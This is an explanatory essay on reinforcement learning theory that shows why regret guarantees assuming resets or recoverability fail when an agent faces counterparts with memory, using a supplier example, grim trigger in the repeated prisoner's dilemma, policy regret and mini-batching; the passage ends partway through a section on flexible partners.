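# AI agents facing counterparts that remember: why learning guarantees that assume a fresh start fail

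## What learning guarantees assume about the past

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error. An agent is a program that repeatedly chooses an action, observes what happens, and receives a number called the reward. It does not know in advance how its environment works, so it uses this experience to choose actions, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes a central problem of the field as balancing exploitation, which means using actions that have earned high rewards so far, with exploration, which means trying others that may earn more. An agent that explores gives up reward now and may enter a situation it cannot leave.

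Theorists have proved many guarantees for such agents, but Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of this theory assumes, openly or tacitly, that an agent can recover from any error. A chess program can recover because every game starts from the same position. But an agent that buys parts, negotiates contracts or contributes to shared software repeatedly meets the same counterparts (people, firms or other AI systems), which can treat it according to what it did before.

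### Episodes, resets and regret

Developers usually train an agent in episodes. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as one video game. The environment then resets to its starting state, and nothing the agent did before the reset affects what happens next. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) lists episodic test environments as one of four foundations of the field. The standard collection of Atari games is episodic, and researchers often split environments with no natural end, such as Minecraft, into episodes. Resets make measurement easy, since each episode gives an independent sample of how well a fixed way of acting performs. But Bowling and Elelimy point out that in real settings nobody can reset the world or return to an earlier state.

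The usual measure of learning is regret, the reward an agent missed by not acting better. Its most common form, external regret, compares the agent with the best single action, repeated in every round, while holding the other side's moves as they were. If aₜ is the agent's action in round t and uₜ is the reward, which may depend on all actions up to then, the external regret after T rounds is

maxₐ E[ Σₜ ( uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) ) ]

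where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs from round 1 to round T. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give the same formula in terms of losses. They also note how odd the comparison becomes when the other side reacts to past actions. The history inside the formula remains the agent's real one, as though the agent had secretly played a while its opponent went on responding to a₁, a₂ and so on.

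Theorists look for sublinear regret, meaning total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A convergence guarantee proves that this average goes to zero. It doesn't specifically limit early regret, so an agent may do badly for a long time as long as later rounds make up for it.

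That is harmless in a bandit problem, where the agent picks one of several options each round and its pick does not affect the options' later rewards. According to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), assuming that rewards are bounded is enough in this setting. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a bad choice loses at most 1, so the agent can safely try every option.

### Finding the way back

Mistakes are harder to undo in most tasks than in a bandit, because an action also changes the situation. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and the action taken. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. An agent can undo a mistake only if some sequence of actions can lead from the bad states to the good ones.

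Two conditions on routes between states recur in the literature. In an ergodic environment, every policy eventually visits every state. In a communicating environment, which is a weaker condition, some policy leads from any given state to any other. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) quantifies the weaker condition with the diameter D, the largest expected time that the fastest route takes from one state to another. An environment is communicating exactly when D is finite.

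Their regret differs from external regret. It is Tρ minus the reward the agent actually collected, where ρ is the best average reward per round that any policy can reach. The benchmark is therefore an agent that behaved well throughout and enjoys the better states that good behaviour leads to. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps track of all environments that fit the data so far, selects the most favourable of them and follows the best policy for that one. With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret satisfies

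regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, from any starting state. The diameter appears because an exploratory action may carry the agent into a bad region, and the way out may take D steps. No cleverer algorithm can remove this dependence altogether. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for large enough S, A, D and T, every algorithm meets some environment where its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T). That leaves a gap between D and √D, and they conjecture that √D is right.

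### A supplier with a memory

For example, a purchasing agent might order parts from one supplier. The agent's payoff is 1 in each round that the supplier trusts it and 0 otherwise. If the agent misses a payment, the supplier stops trusting it from the next round, and then forgives it with probability r in each round after that.

Forgiveness takes 1/r rounds on average and losing trust takes one, so the diameter of this two-state environment is 1/r. At r = 0.5 the diameter is 2, and at r = 0.01 it is 100. At r = 0 the agent can never regain trust, so the diameter is infinite. The environment is communicating for any r above zero, but it is not ergodic in the sense given above, because an agent that always pays never reaches the state of distrust.

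An optimistic learner such as UCRL2 will at some point miss a payment on purpose, because it has no evidence yet that doing so is harmful. The learner loses about 100 units from one such experiment if r = 0.01, which hardly matters over a million rounds, but if r = 0 it loses everything it would have earned afterwards.

The guarantee weakens well before r reaches zero. Regret cannot exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bound is informative only once it drops below T. With two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, that takes about 600,000 rounds at r = 0.5 and about 2.3 billion at r = 0.01. These are worst-case figures with large constants, and a practical agent would learn such a small problem far sooner. The scaling matters more than the exact figures. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the diameter, which here depends only on the supplier's patience.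 At r = 0, Jaksch and colleagues would call the bound vacuous. UCRL2 itself also performs poorly when there are states it cannot reach, because it keeps assigning them the highest possible reward and a small probability of being reached.

A counterpart's memory is part of the environment's state, even though it sits in someone else's head or database and the agent may have to guess at it. Suppose the designers describe the environment only by stock levels, prices and due dates. The same order on the same terms then sometimes brings a delivery and sometimes a refusal, and nothing in the description accounts for the difference, because it leaves out what the supplier remembers. Once the designers add whether the supplier trusts the agent, the next state again depends only on the present state and the agent's action. Restarting the agent's software doesn't reset the environment, because the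 supplier still remembers what happened before.

When r = 0, an agent that skips its first payment forgoes one unit per round for ever, yet its external regret is zero. External regret holds the supplier's later refusals fixed, and against those refusals no other action would have earned anything either. Policy regret would include the loss, because it accounts for how the supplier would have reacted to the alternative.

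### Traps and the assumption of recovery

A trap is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. The distrust state at r = 0 is one. Leike uses an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter to show why no learning method can deal with traps unaided. The agent has two actions, α and β, and could be in either of two environments. In environment 1, α leads to "hell", with reward 0 for ever, and β leads to "heaven", with reward 1 for ever. In environment 2 the actions are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and its first action determines all its later rewards. Its regret after T rounds is as follows.

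| | First action α | First action β |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | T | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 0 | T |

Randomizing the choice does not help. An agent that picks α with probability p has expected regret pT in environment 1 and (1 − p)T in environment 2, and one of these is at least T/2. Every agent therefore has linear regret in at least one environment. More computing power or a better algorithm would not change this, because the agent gets the information it needs only after it has chosen. A buyer who does not know which small liberty will end the relationship with a new supplier is in much the same position.

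Plaut and colleagues classify the ways theorists get around this problem. Some reset the agent periodically, some assume a communicating environment, and others measure regret only from the agent's current state onwards. Under the last approach, an agent stuck in a trap where no action is better than any other counts as a success. Asymptotic optimality, the property that the value of the agent's behaviour approaches the best value still available, has the same weakness. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) warn that their result should be read with caution for this reason. Worse, an agent with this property has to explore every trap, in case it contains something valuable.

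Even Bowling and Elelimy, who reject resets, propose a replacement measure in which the effect of a single fatal mistake shrinks toward zero. At each point in the agent's actual history, they calculate how much it would have gained over the following rounds by changing its policy, then average these gains. At r = 0, a payment missed in round 1 contributes only to the first gain, so the average over T rounds approaches zero as T grows. Bowling and Elelimy chose this measure because one that followed the alternative history all the way would need facts about situations the agent never saw.

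The recoverability assumption rules out traps. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, called an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward remains attainable after any finite sequence of actions. They found that recoverability alone does not ensure that an agent can learn to attain that average, because recovery must also be fast enough. In their illustration of this stronger condition, one person makes k poor moves and then learns how the environment works, while another plays perfectly from the start. The first person must be able to catch up with the second, except for a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows.

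Leike and colleagues use a version based on discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight. Let Vₜ be the discounted value, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, of acting optimally from round t onwards. The environment satisfies their assumption if

sup over π of | E[Vₜ after the optimal policy] − E[Vₜ after policy π] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here π is any policy the agent may have followed before round t, including the worst possible one. An agent that switches to the best policy late must still get most of the value, and the permitted shortfall shrinks the later it switches. Given this and some mild conditions on the discounting, an agent that is asymptotically optimal on average provably has sublinear regret. One example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a random environment from those it considers possible, weighted by plausibility, and acts optimally for it over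 a stretch of rounds.

How demanding the assumption is depends on the discounting. Under geometric discounting, the common choice, each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 or so rounds always hold 99 per cent of the remaining weight, whether the agent is in round ten or round ten million. The agent never becomes more patient, so a recovery of fixed length always takes up the same share of the remaining weight. In the supplier example with r = 0.01, an agent that has just lost the supplier's trust has lost about half its value, however long the two have dealt with each other. The gap in the formula stays near 0.5, so the assumption fails even though the supplier always forgives eventually. Geometric discounting thus excludes a large class of environments that most people would call forgiving. Leike and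 colleagues acknowledge this and suggest discounting whose horizon lengthens over time, such as a weight of e^(−√t)/√t for round t. Under that rule, the same breach loses the agent about a third of the value around round 10,000 and about 5 per cent around round 1,000,000, so the assumption holds. If r = 0, the assumption fails under any discounting, because the agent loses the whole value permanently.

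### Many fresh starts and one long relationship

Developers often judge an agent by its average score over many test episodes, but a counterpart experiences a single, continuing sequence of dealings. In their tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) distinguish the average across many copies of the agent at the same moment from the average for a single copy over time. They call a reward process ergodic when the two averages agree.

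Their opening example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so tests on single trips favour the direct route. Yet a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn nothing more. The mistake comes less from averaging than from assuming that every trip starts with an intact robot. If destruction carries over from trip to trip, even the expected total is higher for the safe route from the 23rd trip on.

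Another example in the tutorial shows a gap between average and typical results that persists even without resets. An agent stakes all its wealth on a fair coin, gaining 50 per cent on heads and losing 40 per cent on tails. Average wealth across all possible runs grows by 5 per cent a round, but wealth in a typical run shrinks by about 5 per cent, because one gain and one loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After two rounds only one run in four is ahead, and a few very lucky runs raise the average. The same gap appears when losses scale with what an agent has already built up, as may well be the case for its standing with a business partner.

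The supplier example shows the contrast clearly. Suppose the agent misses one payment in a hundred. If its developers test it on 10,000 separate orders, each with a new and trusting supplier, every order goes through and the average reward is 1. In one long relationship with r = 0.01, the agent loses trust after about 100 rounds and needs about 100 more to regain it, so the long-run average is 0.5. With r = 0, the long-run average falls to 0. The agent misses payments at the same rate in all three settings. Baumann and colleagues list states with no exit among the things that break ergodicity. They also list the presence of other learning agents, since the same policy may earn different rewards as those agents adapt.

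### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study counterparts with memories through repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can see past moves. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a university course handout, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition changes this because each player can make future cooperation depend on past moves.

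A player who uses grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then defects forever. A player who uses tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's last move. The handout draws both strategies as small machines with a cooperating state and a defecting state, the same structure as in the supplier example. An agent facing tit-for-tat can get its partner to cooperate again by cooperating for one round at a payoff of 0, so the diameter is 1. An agent facing grim trigger can never get its partner out of the defecting state. One experimental defection earns 3 instead of 2, and every later round earns at most 1. The handout calculates that steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner is at least as good for a player who is patient enough, with a discount factor of ½ or more. But a player can use that calculation only if it already knows the partner's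 strategy. A learning agent has to discover the strategy, and the defection that would reveal grim trigger also permanently ends the partner's cooperation.

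## A partner that never forgives the first mistake

Grim trigger ends cooperation for good after one defection. This hurts the punisher too, because mutual defection gives each player only 1 per round, when cooperation could have given each of them 2. The threat can still be useful because a player who knows about it has good reason not to defect, and then the partner never has to carry it out.

### Why punish for ever

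Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner pays from a discount factor γ of ½, a threshold that comes from comparing two totals. Steady cooperation earns 2 in every round, with a discounted value of 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 3 now and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if

2/(1 − γ) ≥ 3 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2γ, so γ must be at least ½. A player who defects gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later round, and a player with γ below ½ gives those later rounds too little weight to be deterred. For other payoffs, *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the threshold as the gain from the first defection (here 3 − 2) divided by the difference between the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and the payoff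 from mutual defection (here 3 − 1).

The threat is also believable. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to start cooperating again first.

A milder partner might defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. The offender then loses 1 in each of those rounds, which deters it only if γ + γ² + … + γᵏ ≥ 1. One round of punishment is never enough when γ is below 1. Two rounds are enough from γ ≈ 0.62, three from about 0.54, and permanent punishment from 0.5. Permanent punishment can therefore sustain cooperation between less patient players than milder punishment can. Slower detection raises the threshold. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) examines a grim trigger that reacts one round late. The offender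 collects 3 twice before the punishment starts, so γ must be at least √½, or about 0.71, to deter it.

Some evidence suggests that learning agents can settle on grim trigger themselves. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses agents that occasionally explore as they learn. It compares two strategies: a version of grim trigger, in which a player cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation, and "win-stay, lose-shift", in which both players defect once after a defection and then cooperate again. When cooperation gives the other player twice what it costs the giver, as with the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, only grim trigger is stable at any combination of exploration rate and patience. When the benefit is four times the cost, win-stay, lose-shift is stable among patient players who explore little, and grim trigger is not. Permanent punishment therefore seems most likely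 when cooperation is worthwhile but not hugely profitable.

### Exploring in one round out of a hundred

The threat deters only players who know about it. Many learning agents explore by a rule called ε-greedy. They usually take the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε they take another at random. For example, a learner might cooperate with a grim-trigger partner but defect in 1 per cent of rounds to see what happens.

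A learner that explores in 1 per cent of rounds first defects after 100 rounds on average. The chance that it has not yet defected is 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. After the first defection, the partner always defects. Even if the learner adapts at once and defects too, except when exploring, it earns only 0.99 per round. Over 10,000 rounds it collects about 10,000, half of what a player who always cooperated would have collected. With a tit-for-tat partner, the same learner would collect about 19,900, only half of one per cent less than by always cooperating, because each exploratory defection earns 3 in that round and 0 in the next, instead of 2 in each.

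Game theorists have long studied players who occasionally make mistakes, under the name "trembling hand". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects this work to exploration in learning agents. Under ε-greedy exploration, mistakes that lose a lot of payoff are as common as those that lose little, while under Boltzmann exploration, another common rule, an agent makes a mistake less often the more payoff it loses. Boltzmann exploration doesn't help much with an unforgiving partner, because the learner has no estimate of how much it will lose by defecting until it has defected.

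Exploring less over time does not solve the problem either. If the learner defects with probability 1/t in each round t from the second on, its chance of reaching round T without a defection is 1/T, which goes to zero. With probability 1/t², the chance stays at about one half however large T gets, but in the runs without a defection the learner never finds out what defection does. Its partner might have cooperated regardless, in which case defection would have earned 3 per round, but the learner cannot tell such a partner from a grim-trigger one until it defects.

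### Two partners who want opposite first moves

In the prisoner's dilemma a cautious learner can at least cooperate always and be sure of 2 from a grim-trigger partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give a game that has no such cautious choice. The learner chooses A or B, and at the same time its partner chooses A, B or a safe action. The learner knows these payoffs to itself:

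| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The learner faces one of two partners. The A-partner plays A as long as the learner does, but switches permanently to the safe action if the learner plays B. The B-partner follows the same rule with A and B swapped. A learner that knew which partner it faced could match that partner's action and earn 2 in every round.

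Without that knowledge, the learner can only choose the probability p of opening with A. With the A-partner, its long-run average is at most 2 if it opens with A and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected average is at most 1 + p. With the B-partner, the expected average is at most 2 − p. These bounds add up to 3, so the smaller is at most 3/2, and the learner reaches 3/2 by tossing a fair coin and sticking to the result. After the first round it knows which partner it has, because it has seen that partner play A or B, but if it guessed wrong, the partner has already switched to the safe action permanently.

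This has the same structure as Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, except that here the trap is a partner who was willing to cooperate. The problem gets worse as the number of possible conventions grows. With k actions and k partners of this kind, some partner requires an opening that the learner chooses with probability at most 1/k, so no learner can guarantee more than 1 + 1/k. With ten conventions, that is 1.1 out of a possible 2.

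### Policy regret and why it must be linear

A learner that opens with the wrong action in this game and keeps playing it has a total external regret of only 2. The other action would have earned 2 more in the first round. In all later rounds the partner plays safe, and both actions earn 1. Yet the learner loses 1 per round for ever. To count that loss, Arora and colleagues define policy regret, which lets the other side react to the alternative:

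maxₐ E[ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) ] − E[ Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

The first term assumes the learner has played action a since the first round, whereas external regret would keep the learner's real history. Loftin and Oliehoek use the same idea for long-run averages and call it adaptive regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt, although it assumes their memory is limited.

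Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep policy regret sublinear against every opponent with unlimited memory. Their short proof uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards.

1. Take any learner. It has to choose its first action before it has seen anything. Let y be an action that it chooses with some probability p greater than zero.
2. Consider an opponent who charges nothing in round 1. From round 2 onwards the opponent charges 1 in every round if the learner's first action was y, and 0 if it was anything else. The learner's later actions make no difference.
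3. The learner opens with y with probability p and then loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds. Its expected loss is p(T − 1).
4. If it had played some other action throughout, it would have lost nothing. Its policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.
5. Its external regret is zero, because in each round every action costs the same once the history is fixed.

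Randomizing the first move does not solve this problem. A learner with ten actions could open with each of them equally often, which lowers p to 0.1. But another opponent might punish all but one of the ten openings, and the learner would then lose nine-tenths of the time. The theorem shows only that each learner has some opponent who defeats it, not how common such opponents are.

The opponent can respond to more than the first move. Arora and colleagues also consider EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that picks each option with a probability based on past results. Their opponent copies the algorithm's calculations and sets the loss for each option equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to choose it. EXP3 keeps shifting away from the options it chooses most often until it chooses all of them equally often, and it goes on losing a fixed amount per round. A player who always chose the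 same option would lose less and less, because the calculated probability of that option would fall.

### When low regret means bad conduct

External regret leaves out losses of this kind, and a learner can even lower it by making the alternatives worse. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action to which the opponent always responds by assigning every action a loss of 1 in the next round. If the algorithm repeats that action, its external regret stops growing because every alternative then has the same loss.

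Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show a milder form of this in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.0 and the other player gets 0. Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 per round. But external regret holds the partner's cooperative moves fixed, so constant defection appears to earn 1.0 and each player has a regret of 0.4 per round. Total regret therefore grows linearly, which counts as a failure to learn. Two players who always defect earn 0.2 per round and have no external regret.

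Over 1,000 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

| | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Always defect | 200.8 | 0 | 399.2 |

Constant defection actually earns 1.0 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 999, as the second row shows. Liu and colleagues point out that any player with sublinear external regret in this game must end up defecting almost all the time, since defection is the better reply to every fixed move. They propose a different measure, under which mutual tit-for-tat has a total regret of at most 0.4, the amount a player could gain by defecting in the last round. So an engineer who successfully trains a purchasing agent to minimize external regret may get an agent that ruins its business relationships.

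### Would a real partner do this?

Loftin and Oliehoek say a partner could reasonably retreat to a "safety" strategy if the other side does not behave as expected, though they grant that grim trigger, which ends cooperation after one slip, may seem unrealistic between partners who want to cooperate. In their conference slides, they add that nobody can predict a new partner's opening move, so a first mismatch is always possible.

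This reply is only partly convincing. Suppose the partner in the two-by-three game receives the same payoffs as the learner. Playing safe guarantees it 1, but whatever it believes about the learner's next move, either A or B will earn it at least 1 on average. It therefore has no reason to play safe unless it dislikes risk or finds its own convention hard to change. It has even less reason to play safe forever, because after watching the learner play B a hundred times in a row, it could switch to B and double its payoff. The reply is more convincing for partners who stop watching, such as a buyer who has signed a long contract with another supplier and no longer sees how reliable the rejected one has become.

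Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest considering only rational partners. Under what they call computational rationality, a partner's strategy must be a best response to its beliefs about the learner, and no simpler strategy may do equally well. A partner who is certain that the learner will always play A cannot use grim trigger, because always playing A earns as much and is simpler. A partner who thinks the learner is equally likely to always play A or always play B would follow whichever the learner chose, so the learner's first move would do no lasting harm. They also suggest limiting how many steps ahead the partner reasons about the learner. Under either restriction, the partner's response still depends on its beliefs. If it takes one mismatch as a sign that the learner will go on choosing at random, the safe action is as good a response as any. Loftin and Oliehoek leave it to future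 work to find learning algorithms with guarantees under these restrictions.

A follow-up paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), suggests that some natural kinds of rationality are not enough. It studies partners that always keep their own external regret low and do well when paired with each other. Such partners could recognize each other by a handshake, an agreed sequence of opening moves that also signals what each side wants. If a newcomer gets the sequence wrong, the partner switches permanently to a standard learning rule that protects it against exploitation. With two actions and a five-move handshake, a newcomer that has never seen the population play fails with probability 31/32. Even after observing half of the 1,024 possible openings, it fails about 48 per cent of the time. In the worst cases, the partner then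 earns 0 out of a possible 1 in every remaining round.

Each of these partners meets a respectable standard of individual rationality, low external regret, and none is vindictive. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a partner who stopped cooperating and fell back on a low-regret rule would end up defecting almost always, much as under grim trigger. Loftin and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs records of how members of the population deal with each other. It can then imitate them long enough to pass the handshake, then commit to a strategy that gives the partner good reason to keep cooperating.

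### Measures that excuse early mistakes

If no learner can avoid linear policy regret, theorists can also use a more lenient measure. Loftin and Oliehoek propose one called open-ended regret. For each alternative strategy, they imagine that an adversary controls the learner for some finite number of rounds, does as much damage as possible and then hands control to that strategy. The benchmark is the best long-run average that any alternative can still guarantee from that point. Open-ended regret is this benchmark minus the learner's own average.

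In the two-by-three game, the adversary would trigger the safe action, so the benchmark is 1. A learner who guesses wrong earns 1 and has zero regret, while one who guesses right earns 2 and has a regret of −1. With a grim-trigger partner in the prisoner's dilemma, the benchmark is again 1, and the learner that explores in 1 per cent of rounds has an open-ended regret of only 0.01, even though it has lost half of what it could have earned. With the supplier who never forgives (r = 0), the benchmark is 0, and even an agent that never pays has no regret.

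Open-ended regret measures only whether the learner eventually makes the best of the options its early moves have left. Even this more lenient standard does not allow a general guarantee. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learner there are partners who forgive any mistake, but ever more slowly, and who keep the learner's open-ended regret above zero.

Bowling and Elelimy defend a similar leniency in their own measure, deviation regret, which compares the agent with alternatives only from situations it actually reached. In one example, the reward is 2 per round for staying in the initial state, 1 for staying in a second state, and −10 for moving between them, with a discount factor of ½. An agent that explores will eventually reach the second state, where staying is worth a discounted total of 2 and going back is worth −10 + ½ · 4 = −8. It should therefore stay, and if it does, its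 deviation regret from then on is zero. Bowling and Elelimy doubt that it makes sense to keep comparing this agent with one that never left the initial state, as policy regret would.

They note that the answer depends on the discount factor. Once γ reaches 11/12, going back is worthwhile, and an agent that stays in the second state incurs deviation regret. With an unforgiving partner, however, the agent can't restore cooperation whatever it does. Suppose one agent always cooperates with a grim-trigger partner, and another defects from the first round on. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value of the partnership at the start is 20 for the cooperator and 12 for the defector. The difference of 8 counts only once, like the missed payment to the unforgiving supplier, so it averages 0.0008 per round over 10,000 rounds. Both agents appear well adapted, though one earns 2 per round and the other 1.

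Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret cannot rank agents, because its benchmark depends on each agent's history. Policy regret can, because its benchmark is the same for every agent. But they see little point in ranking agents by one uninformed guess. In their example, an agent's first action decides whether it will spend its life playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always chooses rock, or Go against a strong player, and the agent knows nothing about this when it chooses.

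That is fair when the guess is blind, but an agent that deals with people or firms can often find something out before it acts. One purchasing agent might ask a new supplier about its payment terms before placing the first order. Another might not ask, pay late and lose the supplier. If the second agent then does as well as it can without that supplier, both agents will have a deviation regret close to zero.

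## Counterparts whose memory is short or fades

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every counterpart with unlimited memory, because a single early move may count against it for ever. Guarantees become possible again if the counterpart forgets. In the simplest case, its memory is bounded. Arora and colleagues call a counterpart m-memory-bounded if the learner's loss in each round depends only on the learner's current action and previous m actions. Tit-for-tat has m = 1 because it copies only the last move. A supplier who charges new customers a set-up fee also has m = 1 if the fee depends only on whether the customer has just switched. Within this limit, the counterpart may react in any way and may react differently in every round.

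### Holding one action for a whole block

Even a memory of one round misleads an ordinary bandit algorithm. In any single round with a tit-for-tat partner, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. The punishment comes a round later, and the algorithm attributes it to whatever action it takes then. Arora and colleagues solve this with mini-batching, which gives the counterpart time to react before the algorithm judges an action:

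1. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds each, where τ is larger than m.
2. At the start of a block, it asks an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as EXP3, for an action.
3. It plays that action in every round of the block. The bandit algorithm gets no feedback during this time.
4. At the end of the block, it gives the algorithm one number, the average loss over the block. The algorithm updates once, as if a single round had passed.
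5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the rounds run out.

Suppose the blocks last 100 rounds and the partner plays tit-for-tat. A block of cooperation that follows a block of defection earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, for an average of 1.98. A block of defection that follows a block of cooperation earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for an average of 1.02. Cooperation looks better by 0.96 per round when blocks are compared, whereas it looked worse by 1 when single rounds were compared.

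After the first m rounds of a block, the counterpart remembers nothing but that block's action, so it treats the learner like someone who has always played it. External regret, measured over blocks, is therefore almost the same as policy regret. The two differ only because of the first m rounds of each block, when the counterpart is still reacting to the previous one. If R(J) is the bandit algorithm's bound on external regret over J rounds, then

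policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + T · m/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, each of which stands for τ real rounds. The second allows a loss of 1 in each of the m distorted rounds per block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Long blocks give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, and short ones contain a larger share of distorted rounds. For a million rounds and R(J) = √J, the bound comes to roughly:

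| Block length | Memory of 1 round | Memory of 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 103,000 | no guarantee |
| 100 | 20,000 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 34,000 | 43,000 |

The best block length grows with the cube root of T, and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). Constants aside, the best block length for a million rounds is about 100, which gives a policy regret of about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary external regret. The average policy regret per round still goes to zero, but more slowly.

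The constants are substantial. For EXP3 with k actions, Arora and colleagues prove a regret bound of (m + 1) · (7k log k)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), plus smaller terms. With two actions and m = 1, that is about 43,000 over a million rounds, using blocks of 47 rounds. At m = 46, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

The learner does not need to know m for any of this. If it does know m, it can ignore the first m losses in each block and choose the block length based on m. Arora and colleagues show that when losses are linear in the action, this makes the bound grow with the cube root of m instead of with m.

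Designers could instead treat every possible sequence of the last m actions as a state and use a method like UCRL2, but with two actions and m = 20 there are more than a million states. Mini-batching avoids this by using a weaker benchmark, which is the best constant action or, in an extension, sequences that change action a fixed number of times.

It also makes experiments longer. A purchasing agent testing late payment would pay late 100 times in a row. The late payments do no lasting damage if the supplier forgets after m rounds, but the agent's designers have to be right about that beforehand.

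### What a fee for switching costs

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(2/3). Dekel and co-authors settled this question in 2014 for learners that see only the loss of the action they took. The counterpart in their lower bound reacts to the past only by adding a loss whenever the learner changes its action. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), this alone forces policy regret of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, so mini-batching has the best possible exponent.

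With blocks of 100 rounds, the block method changes the learner's action at most 10,000 times in a million rounds, so the fees, at 1 per change, total at most 10,000. Blocks of 1,000 would reduce the fees to at most 1,000, but the learner's other losses could then reach about 32,000. The lower bound shows that no other schedule avoids this trade-off. Even the shortest possible memory can therefore increase the loss from having to learn tenfold over a million rounds.

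A self-interested counterpart may be easier to deal with than a worst-case one. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues study two players who each run a standard learning algorithm for their own benefit. Algorithms such as EXP3 are stable, meaning that their choices would hardly change if the last m moves they saw had been different. The total change over T rounds is at most about m√T, and each player's policy regret is at most its external regret plus a multiple of this amount. But this version of policy regret compares the learner's real history only with alternatives that differ in the last m moves, so it leaves out the counterpart's slower reactions. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such players would end up defecting almost always and would still have little regret by this measure.

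### Trial periods of a fixed length

A counterpart does not need a strict memory limit for a learner to recover from mistakes. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo, who studied the problem before policy regret had a name, required only that a learner can find out what a strategy is worth within a fixed time. As Loftin and Oliehoek state the definition, a partner is flexible if each strategy the learner is considering has a long-run value μ such that, from any history,

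E | average payoff over the next s rounds − μ | ≤ c / s^q

where c and q are constants and q is greater than ¼. The constants must be the same for every history. With c = 1 and q = ½, for example, a trial of 100 rounds measures a strategy's value to within 0.1 on average, whether it starts in round ten or round ten million.

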